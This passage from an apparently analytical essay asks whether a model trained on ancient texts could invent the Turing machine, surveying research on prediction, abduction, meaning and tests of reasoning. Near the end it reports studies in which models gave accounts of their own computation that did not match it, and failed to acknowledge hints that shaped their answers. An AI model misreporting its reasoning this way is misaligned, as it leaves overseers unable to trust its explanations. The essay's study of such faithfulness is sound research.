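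On these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret number into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. The string contains no more information than the secret number and the generator's short program for a reasoner with unlimited time, but almost as much as a truly random string of the same length for one with limited time. The new information here is only noise, but other simple processes also create structure.

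The researchers demonstrated this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and its two neighbours' values. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned all there was to learn, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power. All three rules are equally short, but only rule 54 produced much learnable structure.

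Under rule 54, small patterns called gliders travel along the row and collide in regular ways. The rule refers only to a cell and its neighbours, so gliders are not part of it. A model that lacks the computing power to simulate all 48 steps can still predict fairly well if it learns how gliders behave, and the measurements suggest that the models did something like this. When Finzi and colleagues let models write out the intermediate rows, those with enough computing power suddenly did better. The measured structure fell sharply at the same point, probably because these models had learned to apply the rule step by step and no longer needed the shortcuts.

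This is encouraging for the thought experiment because it suggests that limited computing power can push a model towards concepts that played no part in producing its data. But gliders helped the models predict the data they were trained on. Epiplexity also measures only how much structure a model absorbs, not what the structure is about. A library could contain a lot of learnable structure without teaching a model anything that leads to a theory of procedures.

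### The cost of searching

The figures below illustrate how long it might take to find the Turing machine among the things a 5th-century model could write, if it is there. They are not measurements.

Suppose a definition takes 150 words, and the model gives each correct word a probability of 1 in 50. Each word adds log₂ 50, or about 5.64, bits of improbability, for a total of about 847 bits. The model would write the definition about once in 10²⁵⁵ attempts, so blind sampling will not find it. This overstates the difficulty, because many wordings would do. If five words would serve equally well at every point, the total would fall to about 498 bits, but blind sampling would still succeed only about once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts.

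Working through ideas is more promising than sampling words. Suppose the route to the definition has fifteen steps, such as replacing the page with a tape or limiting the number of symbols, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of taking each step correctly. What happens next depends on the checking:

| When someone checks the work | Attempts needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ |
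| After every five steps | 3 × 20⁵, or about 10 million |
| After every step | 15 × 20, or 300 |

At a million attempts a second, the search would take about a million years with a single check at the end, and about ten seconds with a check after every five steps.

The checker doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it accepts every correct step and one in twenty wrong steps. About half the accepted steps will then be wrong, and only about one chain in 22,000 will be correct throughout. If a reliable final check can pick out that chain, the whole search takes about three and a half million attempted steps, which is far more than 300 but far fewer than 10¹⁹.

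Finzi and colleagues observed this kind of growth in a real model when they hid some cells in a starting row and had it predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every possible combination of their values and eliminating those that did not fit.

Of the steps towards a Turing machine, those in a proof are the easy ones to check. A careful reader can check them against agreed rules, and so can a computer if the proof is in a formal language. AlphaZero's results could also be checked reliably, because the rules of chess determine who has won each game.

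Steps towards a definition are harder to judge, because a definition can be more or less useful but not false. A judge who had read Turing could recognise progress, but in doing so would leak the answer. A fairer test would use only the corpus, checking whether a proposed scheme for writing instructions can express Euclid's subtraction method, multiplication with counting rods and Pāṇini's replacement rules. A more general scheme would pass more of these checks, which a 5th-century reader could run by hand. But setting this test would already give the model the question of what all procedures have in common.

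### Predicting a text and modelling its source

Pre-training checks each prediction against the actual next word in the text. Sutskever argues that this is enough to make a model learn about much more than words. He gives Huang the example of a detective novel in which the detective gathers everyone on the last page and is about to name the criminal. To predict that name well, he says, a model must understand the clues. He describes text as a "projection of the world" and says that a network that predicts text very accurately learns some representation of the process that produced it.

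Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Finzi and colleagues point out that a crime novelist can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, whereas the reader has to work from the clues to the murderer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the mathematical example of a list in which each row shows the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Writing the row "3,599, 59, 61" takes one multiplication, but predicting "59" after "3,599" means factorising, which is much harder. With very large primes, factorising is beyond any practical method known for ordinary computers.

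Finzi and colleagues found a small example of a model gaining an ability that the program generating its data lacked. The program produced long sequences from an alphabet of eight symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depended on the one before. The model saw only part of the table of probabilities and learned to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The program had the whole table and never estimated anything.

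In another experiment, they trained models on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Reconstructing the moves from the final position is the harder task, and models trained on it were later better at judging who was winning. This may matter for the ancient corpus, because Euclid states each theorem before its proof. A model trained on the *Elements* therefore has to predict the steps to a conclusion it has already been given.

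Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to the claim that a model trained on human text must stop improving at human level. It does not show that training will produce superhuman abilities, and Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models obviously won't factorise large numbers this way. Several readers objected to his further claim that the prediction task is harder than being a human. One complained that an argument about what the models are trained to do cannot establish the title's claim about what they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar distinction in defence of the models, arguing that they are trained to predict the next token but that this leaves open how they do it.

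In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever disputed the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". These statements are compatible because the first concerns what the training task makes possible and the second concerns what existing models have learned from it.

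A model could predict the 5th-century corpus better by doing quite a lot of reasoning, such as working out the answers in the *Sunzi Suanjing* or applying Pāṇini's rules to Sanskrit words. But no author used Turing's concept, and no event they described depended on it, so on the face of it, having the concept would not improve the model's predictions.

A defender of the predictor argument could reply that the concept might help indirectly. The corpus contains many procedures, and a single mechanism for following any list of instructions might take up less of the model's capacity than a separate mechanism for each. The gliders suggest that models can acquire useful general notions of this kind. That seems possible, but a model could have such a mechanism without having the idea of a universal machine. It would still have to describe what it was doing, turn the description into a definition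 and prove something with it. None of this would help it predict 5th-century prose. If the concept appeared, it would more likely come from later prompting or training, or from abduction, which means proposing a hypothesis because it would explain something puzzling.

### Outplaying the players

In a well-known chess experiment, some models surpassed the players they learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess. The records contained only the moves and result of each game, with no pictures of the board or explanation of the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Against the chess program Stockfish, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not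 surpass its players.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of players at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature makes the model's choice more like a majority vote among the players.

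Suppose a hundred players each find the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise choose equally among six worse ones. Each worse move then comes up 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies will play the best move 40% of the time, but one that always chooses the most common move will play it every time. In the experiment, most of the gain came from a few positions, where the lower temperature helped the model avoid serious mistakes.

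Voting works when people make different mistakes and the right answer is more popular than any one wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the third model failed because stronger players choose more similar moves, which leaves less random error to remove. Voting can make things worse if everyone shares the same mistake. If nearly every astronomer in a corpus puts the Earth at the centre, a model trained on it would be even more likely to do the same at a lower temperature. Voting also can't produce an idea that nobody has proposed. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows that errors were removed and is not evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

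A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examined other ways a model can surpass its sources. It used text about fictional people and places, generated by simulated experts who each knew only part of the truth. When a hundred experts were right about just 20% of the facts but made independent mistakes, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Models also did well when the experts shared misconceptions, provided that each expert wrote mostly about subjects they knew; in that case, the model learned which experts to follow on each subject.

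The most relevant test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governed that place. When asked who governed the person's birthplace, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate step. Varying the wording of the individual facts raised accuracy without that step from 34% to 37%, which is modest support for Evans's suggestion to enlarge an old corpus by paraphrasing it.

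These were small models, and stronger ones may well do better. The test resembles one part of the thought experiment, since a model trained on both Euclid and Pāṇini could join their ideas. But every question about birthplaces could be answered by combining facts already in the text. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", and coming up with the Turing machine would require something of that kind.

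### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a predictor with no limits on time or memory. It starts with every program that can run on a fixed universal Turing machine and gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs whose output doesn't match the text so far. Each remaining program's prediction of the next symbol counts in proportion to its weight.

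If a program of L bits produces the text, this predictor never discards that program, so it gives the whole text a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ. Its total penalty, in the sense used for training language models, is therefore at most L bits, however long the text becomes. If L is 10,000, for example, the predictor can give the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less at most 10,000 times. A similar limit holds when chance plays a part in producing the text, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

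Solomonoff's guarantee does not depend on what the people who wrote the text knew. If the simplest explanation of their astronomical records involves a law they never noticed, the predictor will use that law once there are enough records. The result therefore shows that prediction can, in principle, go beyond what the writers understood.

Solomonoff's result proves much less about real models. No computer can run his procedure exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will go on to print another symbol, a problem related to the one Turing proved undecidable. The guarantee may also be empty for a corpus of limited size. If the shortest program that produces ancient literature is longer than the surviving literature itself, a bound of L bits doesn't guarantee any accuracy in predicting what survives. The data-processing inequality still applies, so even this predictor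 could not discover the moons of Jupiter from texts that contain no information about them.

A predictor with unlimited compute might even have less use for new concepts than a limited one. It could apply rule 54 as many times as necessary without the concept of a glider, which helps only a reasoner with too little compute to do that.

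## Arguments that text alone cannot produce new concepts

Solomonoff's ideal predictor could go beyond what its sources understood, but no real system works that way. Several researchers argue that a learner with only text, such as a language model, cannot come up with a concept its sources lacked. Their reasons differ widely, and some are much stronger for the discovery of Jupiter's moons than for the invention of the Turing machine.

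### Repeating the majority view

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on every scientific text written up to then. They assume that the model's only standard of truth is how often a claim appears in those texts. Since nearly all of them put the Earth at the centre of the universe, the model would describe Galileo's view as a delusion. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe.

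In "Theory Is All You Need," Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that people do better than language models because they can hold a belief that goes beyond the evidence, then run experiments that produce new evidence. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte concluded that a machine carrying a person would never fly, because no bird heavier than 50 pounds can. In 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

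Felin and Holweg are right that a base model simply asked about the heavens would repeat the majority view. But a model can learn more from a corpus than how common each view is. The majority view won't help it predict the next sentence in a text by Copernicus, so it has to learn something about how a Copernican argues. The models that Abreu and colleagues trained even learned which experts to follow on which subjects. Prompting or further training could then get the model to compare the two systems instead of reporting the consensus.

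It is less clear whether the texts of 1633 were enough to decide the matter. Galileo had already published his telescope observations, so they would be in the corpus. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026) call the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter "irrefutable evidence" that the Earth is not the centre of the cosmos. That is too strong, because Brahe's earlier system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, predicts the same phases. A careful human reader might also have wanted more observations before choosing.

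The flight example has a similar weakness, because someone who read the published evidence more carefully than LeConte had good reason to think that flight was possible. LeConte had found a correlation between weight and flight but had not explained what keeps a bird in the air. Otto Lilienthal made many successful glides before a crash killed him in 1896, and the Wrights studied his data. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the case with hindsight, and plenty of other people have believed things against the evidence and been wrong.

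Heliocentrism is an awkward example of a new concept because Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the 3rd century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Archimedes described the proposal in *The Sand-Reckoner*. A model trained on 5th-century text would only need to favour an existing minority view. This complicates any experiment with astronomy from before Copernicus, since a model that proposed a Sun-centred system might be repeating one from its training data.

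Aristarchus proposed in antiquity that the Earth orbits the Sun, and most ancient writers rejected the idea. No ancient writer discussed the Turing machine, so the idea had neither a precedent nor a majority against it. A reader can also check a proof without counting the authorities for and against it. Felin and Holweg allow that a model might produce new knowledge through "random flukes". A fluke could be enough if the model, or a checker attached to it, can recognise its value.

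Felin and Holweg say in a footnote that formulating a problem takes a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and this is their most relevant point for the case of the Turing machine. The Wright brothers divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what data to look for. The reply about frequency doesn't explain how a model trained on 5th-century text would arrive at the question of what all procedures have in common. However, Felin and Holweg say in another footnote that future AI systems might replicate the kind of reasoning they regard as human.

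*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, bases a similar conclusion on how neural networks fit data. A network trained on points from part of the curve y = x² can fill in values between those points, but it goes wrong outside their range. The post therefore argues that a model probably could not read about pendulums and work out, as Galileo did, that the time of a swing depends on the pendulum's length and not its weight. It notes that small networks sometimes learn an exact rule for arithmetic after long training, but predicts that this will be rare. Unlike a curve-fitting network, however, a language model can also write down "y = x²" and calculate with the formula.

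### A leap without an error signal

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's classification of inference. Suppose that rain always makes a courtyard wet. Deduction is inferring from this rule and a shower of rain that the courtyard is wet. Induction is inferring the rule from many showers and wet courtyards. Abduction is proposing, from a wet courtyard, that it has rained, which may be wrong, since someone may have emptied a bucket. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also counts proposing a new rule to explain a surprising result as abduction.

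Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack abduction. Zahavy's test case is general relativity, which Einstein could not have found by induction because the older theory made almost no errors to learn from. He also could not have deduced the theory's axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. On this account, he found them by imagining a bodily experience, and a model trained on text has no such experience.

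Einstein's route began in 1905 with special relativity, which covers observers who move at constant velocity. Two years later, while writing a review of the subject, he realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would appear to fall to the floor as they do on Earth. He concluded that, within a small region, acceleration and gravity have the same effects.

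Einstein took until 1915 to turn this idea into equations. In 1912 and 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right ones, but rejected them because they mistakenly believed that they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. They published a worse theory instead. Einstein abandoned it in 1915 and presented the final equations on 25 November.

The claim that Einstein had almost no error signal is fair for the start of this search. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers had tried to explain it with an undiscovered planet. The anomaly did little to suggest Einstein's theory, but it mattered a good deal at the end, when it helped him choose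 between versions. As Zahavy recounts, the 1913 version failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and on 18 November 1915 Einstein announced that his new equations explained it.

A contradiction between two theories is also a kind of error signal. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, which contradicts special relativity. Zahavy concedes that a model searching the scientific literature for inconsistencies could plausibly notice such a conflict, much as it might find a bug in a program. He also counts proposing a field theory of gravity, modelled on electromagnetism, as deduction. He thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest. The only step left out of reach is choosing the assumptions that resolve the conflict.

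Even here, it is unclear whether models lack abduction. Zahavy cites ARC-AGI as an existing test of the abductive leap. In its puzzles, the solver has to find a hidden rule from two to five examples. By that standard, a model that solves new puzzles of this type is already doing abduction, though it would still lack the imagined bodily experience.

The evidence that this experience is necessary comes mostly from Einstein's descriptions of how he thought, including his remark that words seemed to play no part in it. But those descriptions cover only how one person found the theory, and someone else might have found it differently. The thought experiment about the box fits into a short paragraph, and many texts describe what it is like to fall. Zahavy also mentions discoveries that grew out of strong beliefs rather than physical sensations, such as Kepler's Neoplatonic conviction that the Sun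 must be central. The founding texts of Neoplatonist philosophy date from the 3rd to the 5th centuries, so a reader could get that conviction from ancient books.

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, gives a reason to doubt that sensory data is what models most need. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, because language leaves out so much. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up only about 3. A short description of a scene also leaves far fewer possible continuations to consider than a film of it does. This suggests that text is a better medium for general reasoning than Zahavy's argument implies, though Rothschild was writing about the systems of 2024 and his argument does not show that sensory experience would add nothing.

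Zahavy proposes giving models simulated physical worlds to experiment in, but says this remedy is tailored to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs the same leap, but with the imagination working on abstract structures. Turing did imagine a bodily situation, in which a person can see only a few squares of paper at a time. But the person is reading and writing symbols, and a text-trained model has plenty of material about that.

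The missing error signal is a more serious problem. Einstein had two theories that contradicted each other, but the lack of a definition of "procedure" did not cause a contradiction in any ancient theory. The closest thing to an error signal in the 5th-century corpus may be the record of failed constructions that made Pappus suspicious.

### Words without things

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) use a story about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on text cannot know what any word means. If they are right, a text-trained model could hardly get credit for building a concept out of "symbol" and "instruction", because it would not know what either word means.

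Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies so well that it cuts the cable and replies in that speaker's place. It handles small talk without difficulty. Then the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only send a stock reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks the speaker, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help.

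Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is always about something outside language. A corpus contains only the expressions. If the expressions do not determine what they relate to, no learner can recover meaning from them, regardless of its ability or how much text it has.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. "Justice" has no obvious object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both have meaning. They argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role theory. For example, people could recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that exists only online, because they know that people pay for a stamp to have a letter delivered. Text contains clues to these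 relations because people were using the concepts when they wrote it, just as the movements of the Moon contain clues to the law of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus is missing part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the conceptual-role reply even for logical words such as "and", which suit that reply best. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, that models may inherit reference from the community whose texts they learn from. Most people who refer to the Andromeda galaxy have likewise never seen it. The survey also reports that language-processing researchers were split about evenly in 2022 on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial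 sense.

Part of the question has a mathematical answer. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked whether the probabilities of sentences reveal which sentences follow from which. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Let x be "John has at least two cats" and y be "John has a cat", and let p(xy) be the probability that a speaker says x and then y. They proved that

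x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx).

If sentence x implies sentence y, anyone who believes x also believes y, so after saying x a speaker is just as likely to say y as to repeat x. After saying y, however, a speaker is less likely to say x than to repeat y. For example, some people who say that John has a cat believe he has only one, and they will never go on to say that he has two. An ideal predictor could therefore work out from text alone which sentence implies the other.

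Real speakers do not talk like this, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved a similar result for speakers who try to be both informative and brief. They also estimated how much text the test would need if a reader only counted sentences. Testing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training corpus, and testing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. Ancient literature contains far fewer than 10¹⁰ sentences, so a model would have to generalise from similar sentences instead of counting exact repetitions.

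*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried a similar test on real models. The test identified entailment well above chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. The researchers traced this to redundancy in human writing, which the theory had not handled properly. The models had evidently picked up information about entailment, but the theorem does not explain how it shows up in their probabilities.

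Bender and Koller also argued that a model trained on every well-formed Java program on GitHub could not run a program, because code does not state what it does. Critics replied that programmers often include tests, such as a line asserting that x equals 3. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) supports Bender and Koller with a result about a learner that can check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as 2 + 6 does, a finite number of checks is enough. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position in the order to represent the value. But if values can change with context, as the value of x does in most programs, there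 are languages for which no finite number of checks is enough.

Ancient mathematics includes something like these tests, such as the worked multiplication in the *Sunzi Suanjing*, which comes with its answer. Bender and Koller say that a learner can use tests only if its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That claim seems doubtful for worked sums, because the answer is part of the text that the model is learning to predict.

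The octopus argument is also weakest when the subject is symbols. The machine that turns 1011 into 1100 has nothing in it connecting those marks to eleven or twelve objects, and the octopus could follow the same table of rules. Bender and Koller themselves acknowledge that people can communicate about abstract worlds as well as physical ones. If the octopus had trouble with Turing's paper, it would most likely be with the appeal to what a person at a desk can take in at a glance, which is a small part of the definition.

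### Concepts a learner cannot yet express

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a broader argument, which applies to people as well as machines. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace it through three versions. The central idea is that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. Suppose a learner has to work out that "dax" means "small or red". To test that hypothesis, the learner must already be able to think "small or red". Experience can show that "dax" goes with this concept, but it cannot supply the concept. In 1975 Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than one they already have.

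In 1981 Jerry Fodor argued that most everyday concepts have no definition in simpler terms. If so, people cannot build them out of other concepts, and even the concept of a carburettor must in some sense be innate. He made an exception for technical concepts that people introduce by definition, such as "prime number". By 2008 he thought that even "green or triangular" could not be learned. The argument extends to neural networks, because a network's design determines the possible settings of its weights, and training only selects among them.

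The developmental psychologist Susan Carey replied with an account of how children learn to count. At first, a child recites "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. *Concept Alignment* (2024) describes such words as placeholders that gradually gain meaning. The child connects the first few words with small groups of objects, notices that the next word goes with one more object, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. According to Carey, the resulting concept of number goes beyond anything the child had at birth.

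Georges Rey, another philosopher, objected that a child who can make this generalisation must already have had the raw ability to express it. On his view, the child gains a concept that is usable in practice, but no new expressive power in principle. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that this practical gain is the important one. People can probably already express anything that a computer can compute, so they have no more expressive power to gain. But their time and memory are limited, and combining simple concepts into more complex ones changes what they can manage to think about. Similarly, no program can add to what the programming language Python can express, but a good library makes many tasks feasible that would otherwise take too long.

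The Turing machine is a clear case of a concept that people can define in old vocabulary. A teacher in the 5th century could have explained it as follows:

> A scribe has a strip of squares and can always add more at either end. Each square is empty or holds one sign from a short list. The scribe looks at one square at a time and remembers one word from another short list. The scribe follows a table that gives, for each word and each sign, either an instruction to stop or three instructions: what to write in the square, whether to move one square left or right or stay, and which word to remember next.

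Greek, Latin and Sanskrit all had words for the parts of a Turing machine. A follower of Aristotle could accept even the endless tape, because it is never infinite at any one time. The Turing machine, like "prime number", is therefore a concept that Fodor's 1981 argument allows people to construct, and a model trained on the ancient corpus would have all the parts.

In this sense every definable concept is a combination of older ones. Turing, too, would then only have recombined, so the claim that models can only recombine would not show that a model could not do what he did. A model that produced the description of the scribe as one of a million odd descriptions of scribes, and never returned to it, would not have introduced the concept. To do that, it would have to work out what follows from the definition, for example by writing one scribe's table on another scribe's strip.

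The practical gain that Rule and Piantadosi describe also matters for language models. Once "machine" has an exact meaning, "a machine that can imitate any other machine" is a short phrase. Without the term, the idea would take a long paragraph, and a model would be much less likely to come across it. A language model can define a term in its chain of thought and use it in the next line, so it can benefit from new concepts while it works on a problem. But its weights normally stay the same, so it will start the next problem without the term unless someone gives it its earlier reasoning or trains it on that reasoning.

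### Passing on culture

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues compare language models to writing, printing and libraries, which let people learn what others already know but do not discover anything. Children make discoveries by acting on the world and seeing what happens. They argue that a language model can pass on knowledge but cannot innovate, because it learns by imitating what people wrote.

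In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik supported this view with an experiment on tools. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. Children and adults usually chose the useful object, and the language models tested did so less reliably. Felin and Holweg cite the paper when they describe models as less innovative than children. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were early. The task was also to find a new use for a familiar object, which falls far short of introducing a concept.

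Gopnik restated the general view in *Science* in 2025, with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They described large models as cultural and social technologies, comparable to print, markets and bureaucracies, and argued against treating them mainly as intelligent agents. This claim is about the place of models in society and does not depend on their performance in any particular test.

The contrast between transmitting and innovating has not held up well as a claim about what models can do. Rothschild points out that even a model that only repeated existing passages would have to choose the right one for each new question, which is a hard inference problem. A model can also explore without acting on the physical world. Mathematicians explore by trying a construction and working out whether it does what they want, and a model can do this in writing. Zahavy, who is skeptical of language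 models' creativity, notes that AI systems have produced verified solutions to open research questions, and models have since found many more new proofs.

Gopnik and her colleagues could reasonably answer that people posed those questions and supplied most of the concepts in them, but they would then be giving up the claim that models only transmit what people already know. The Turing machine example bears on the narrower claim that models can solve problems but cannot introduce the concepts that make new problems possible.

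## How to tell reasoning from recombination

If the 5th-century model wrote a correct definition of the Turing machine, testers would have to find out whether it had reasoned, recombined old phrases about scribes and rules, or repeated a modern footnote accidentally included in its training data.

### Stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that holds an hour's sensible conversation without thinking. Programmers first list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies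 belongs to the programmers.

Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and plays each one's moves against the other. The player looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know the method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

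Block himself estimates that the list would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is challenging a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply about a definition, but someone testing a real model only has to worry about machines that could exist. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out what physics allows in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). According to his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a machine that relied on stored conversations could keep up a conversation for no more than a few seconds.

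Good answers are evidence that a model isn't just retrieving stored ones when there are too many possible questions for anyone to have stored every answer. Turing machines make such questions easy to produce. The table for a machine that adds 1 has six rules, and each rule could give any of 27 instructions (three symbols to write, three moves and three next states). That makes 27⁶, or about 387 million, possible tables of the same size. A tester could pick one at random, choose a starting tape and ask what the machine will do, and the answer would not be in any ancient library.

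A passage that a language model has not stored may still be a product of recombination. A model that has learned how passages about scribes usually continue can produce new ones without having stored any of them. A good test of reasoning therefore needs questions whose usual continuation is a wrong answer.

### Carrying out the steps and having the concept

A model could run all those random tables correctly and still lack the concept of a Turing machine, just as a 5th-century tax clerk could use counting rods every day without wondering what all procedures have in common.

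Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a simple case in which a model's explanation didn't match its internal computation. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimates that the total is near 92 while another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add.

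A model can also have the concept and still make errors, just as someone who understands long multiplication can make a slip. Accuracy in running tables is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has the concept. Rejecting a table that gives two different instructions for the same state and symbol, or writing a table for a task it had never met, would be better evidence. The strongest evidence would be reasoning about tables themselves, as Turing did when he put one machine's description on another machine's tape. These abilities come in degrees, so some cases will be borderline.

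### How much an output counts

An output is evidence of reasoning to the extent that it is more likely if the model reasoned than if it recombined. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the output = odds before × P(output if reasoning) / P(output if recombination).

The numbers below are invented. They compare a correct table of instructions, which the model then uses on ten new problems, with a vague remark that a clerk following rules could calculate anything.

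| Output | Probability if reasoning | Probability if recombination | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague remark about a clerk | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Correct table | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 |
| At least nine of ten new problems solved, given the table | 0.8 | 0.008 | 100 |

Suppose a sceptical reader starts with odds of 1 to 99, or a 1% chance, that the model can reason its way to the concept. The vague remark raises the odds only to 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5%. Ancient authors wrote about clerks, rules and the power of number, so a model could easily combine them in a sentence without reasoning its way to the concept. The remark is also false, as Turing proved, so a model that had thought the matter through might be less likely to make it.

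Together, the table and the solved problems have a ratio of 50 × 100, or 5,000, which raises the odds to 5,000 to 99, a probability of about 98%. This evidence is strong because a recombining model would hardly ever produce it, even though a reasoning model would produce it only 4% of the time. Two readers would probably disagree mostly about the figure of 0.001, which they have to state to do the calculation.

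### What a good test has to control

Even a small chance of leakage can greatly weaken this result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the corpus contains a description of Turing's machine, and that a model trained on it would pass the whole test 40% of the time. A model that did not reason would then have about a 0.4% chance of passing, compared with 4% for one that did. The ratio between these chances falls from 5,000 to about 10, and the final probability that the model reasoned falls from 98% to about 9%.

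Testers could ask the model about later events, such as who became emperor in 527. If it answers "Justinian", later text has leaked into its training data. This happened with talkie, whose training data was meant to end in 1930 but included information about Roosevelt's presidency. Testers would also have to search the corpus, because a history quiz would not reveal a footnote comparing Pāṇini's grammar to a computer program. Original texts are safer than modern translations, because a translator might write "algorithm" where the ancient author wrote "method".

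Prompts can give away the answer too. Asking the model whether it used a hint is not a reliable way to find out. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven leading models and found that most of them rarely acknowledged supplied information that had influenced their answers, while the rest credited information that had no influence. Comparing the model's answers to the same question with and without the hint is a better test.

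Testers must also report every attempt. With the invented figures above, a recombining model writes a correct table once in a thousand attempts. If the testers make a thousand attempts and publish only the best, such a model has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct table. A reasoning model would almost certainly produce one too, so the ratio for the table drops from 50 to about 1.6. New problems set afterwards would still be informative if the testers report all the answers to them.

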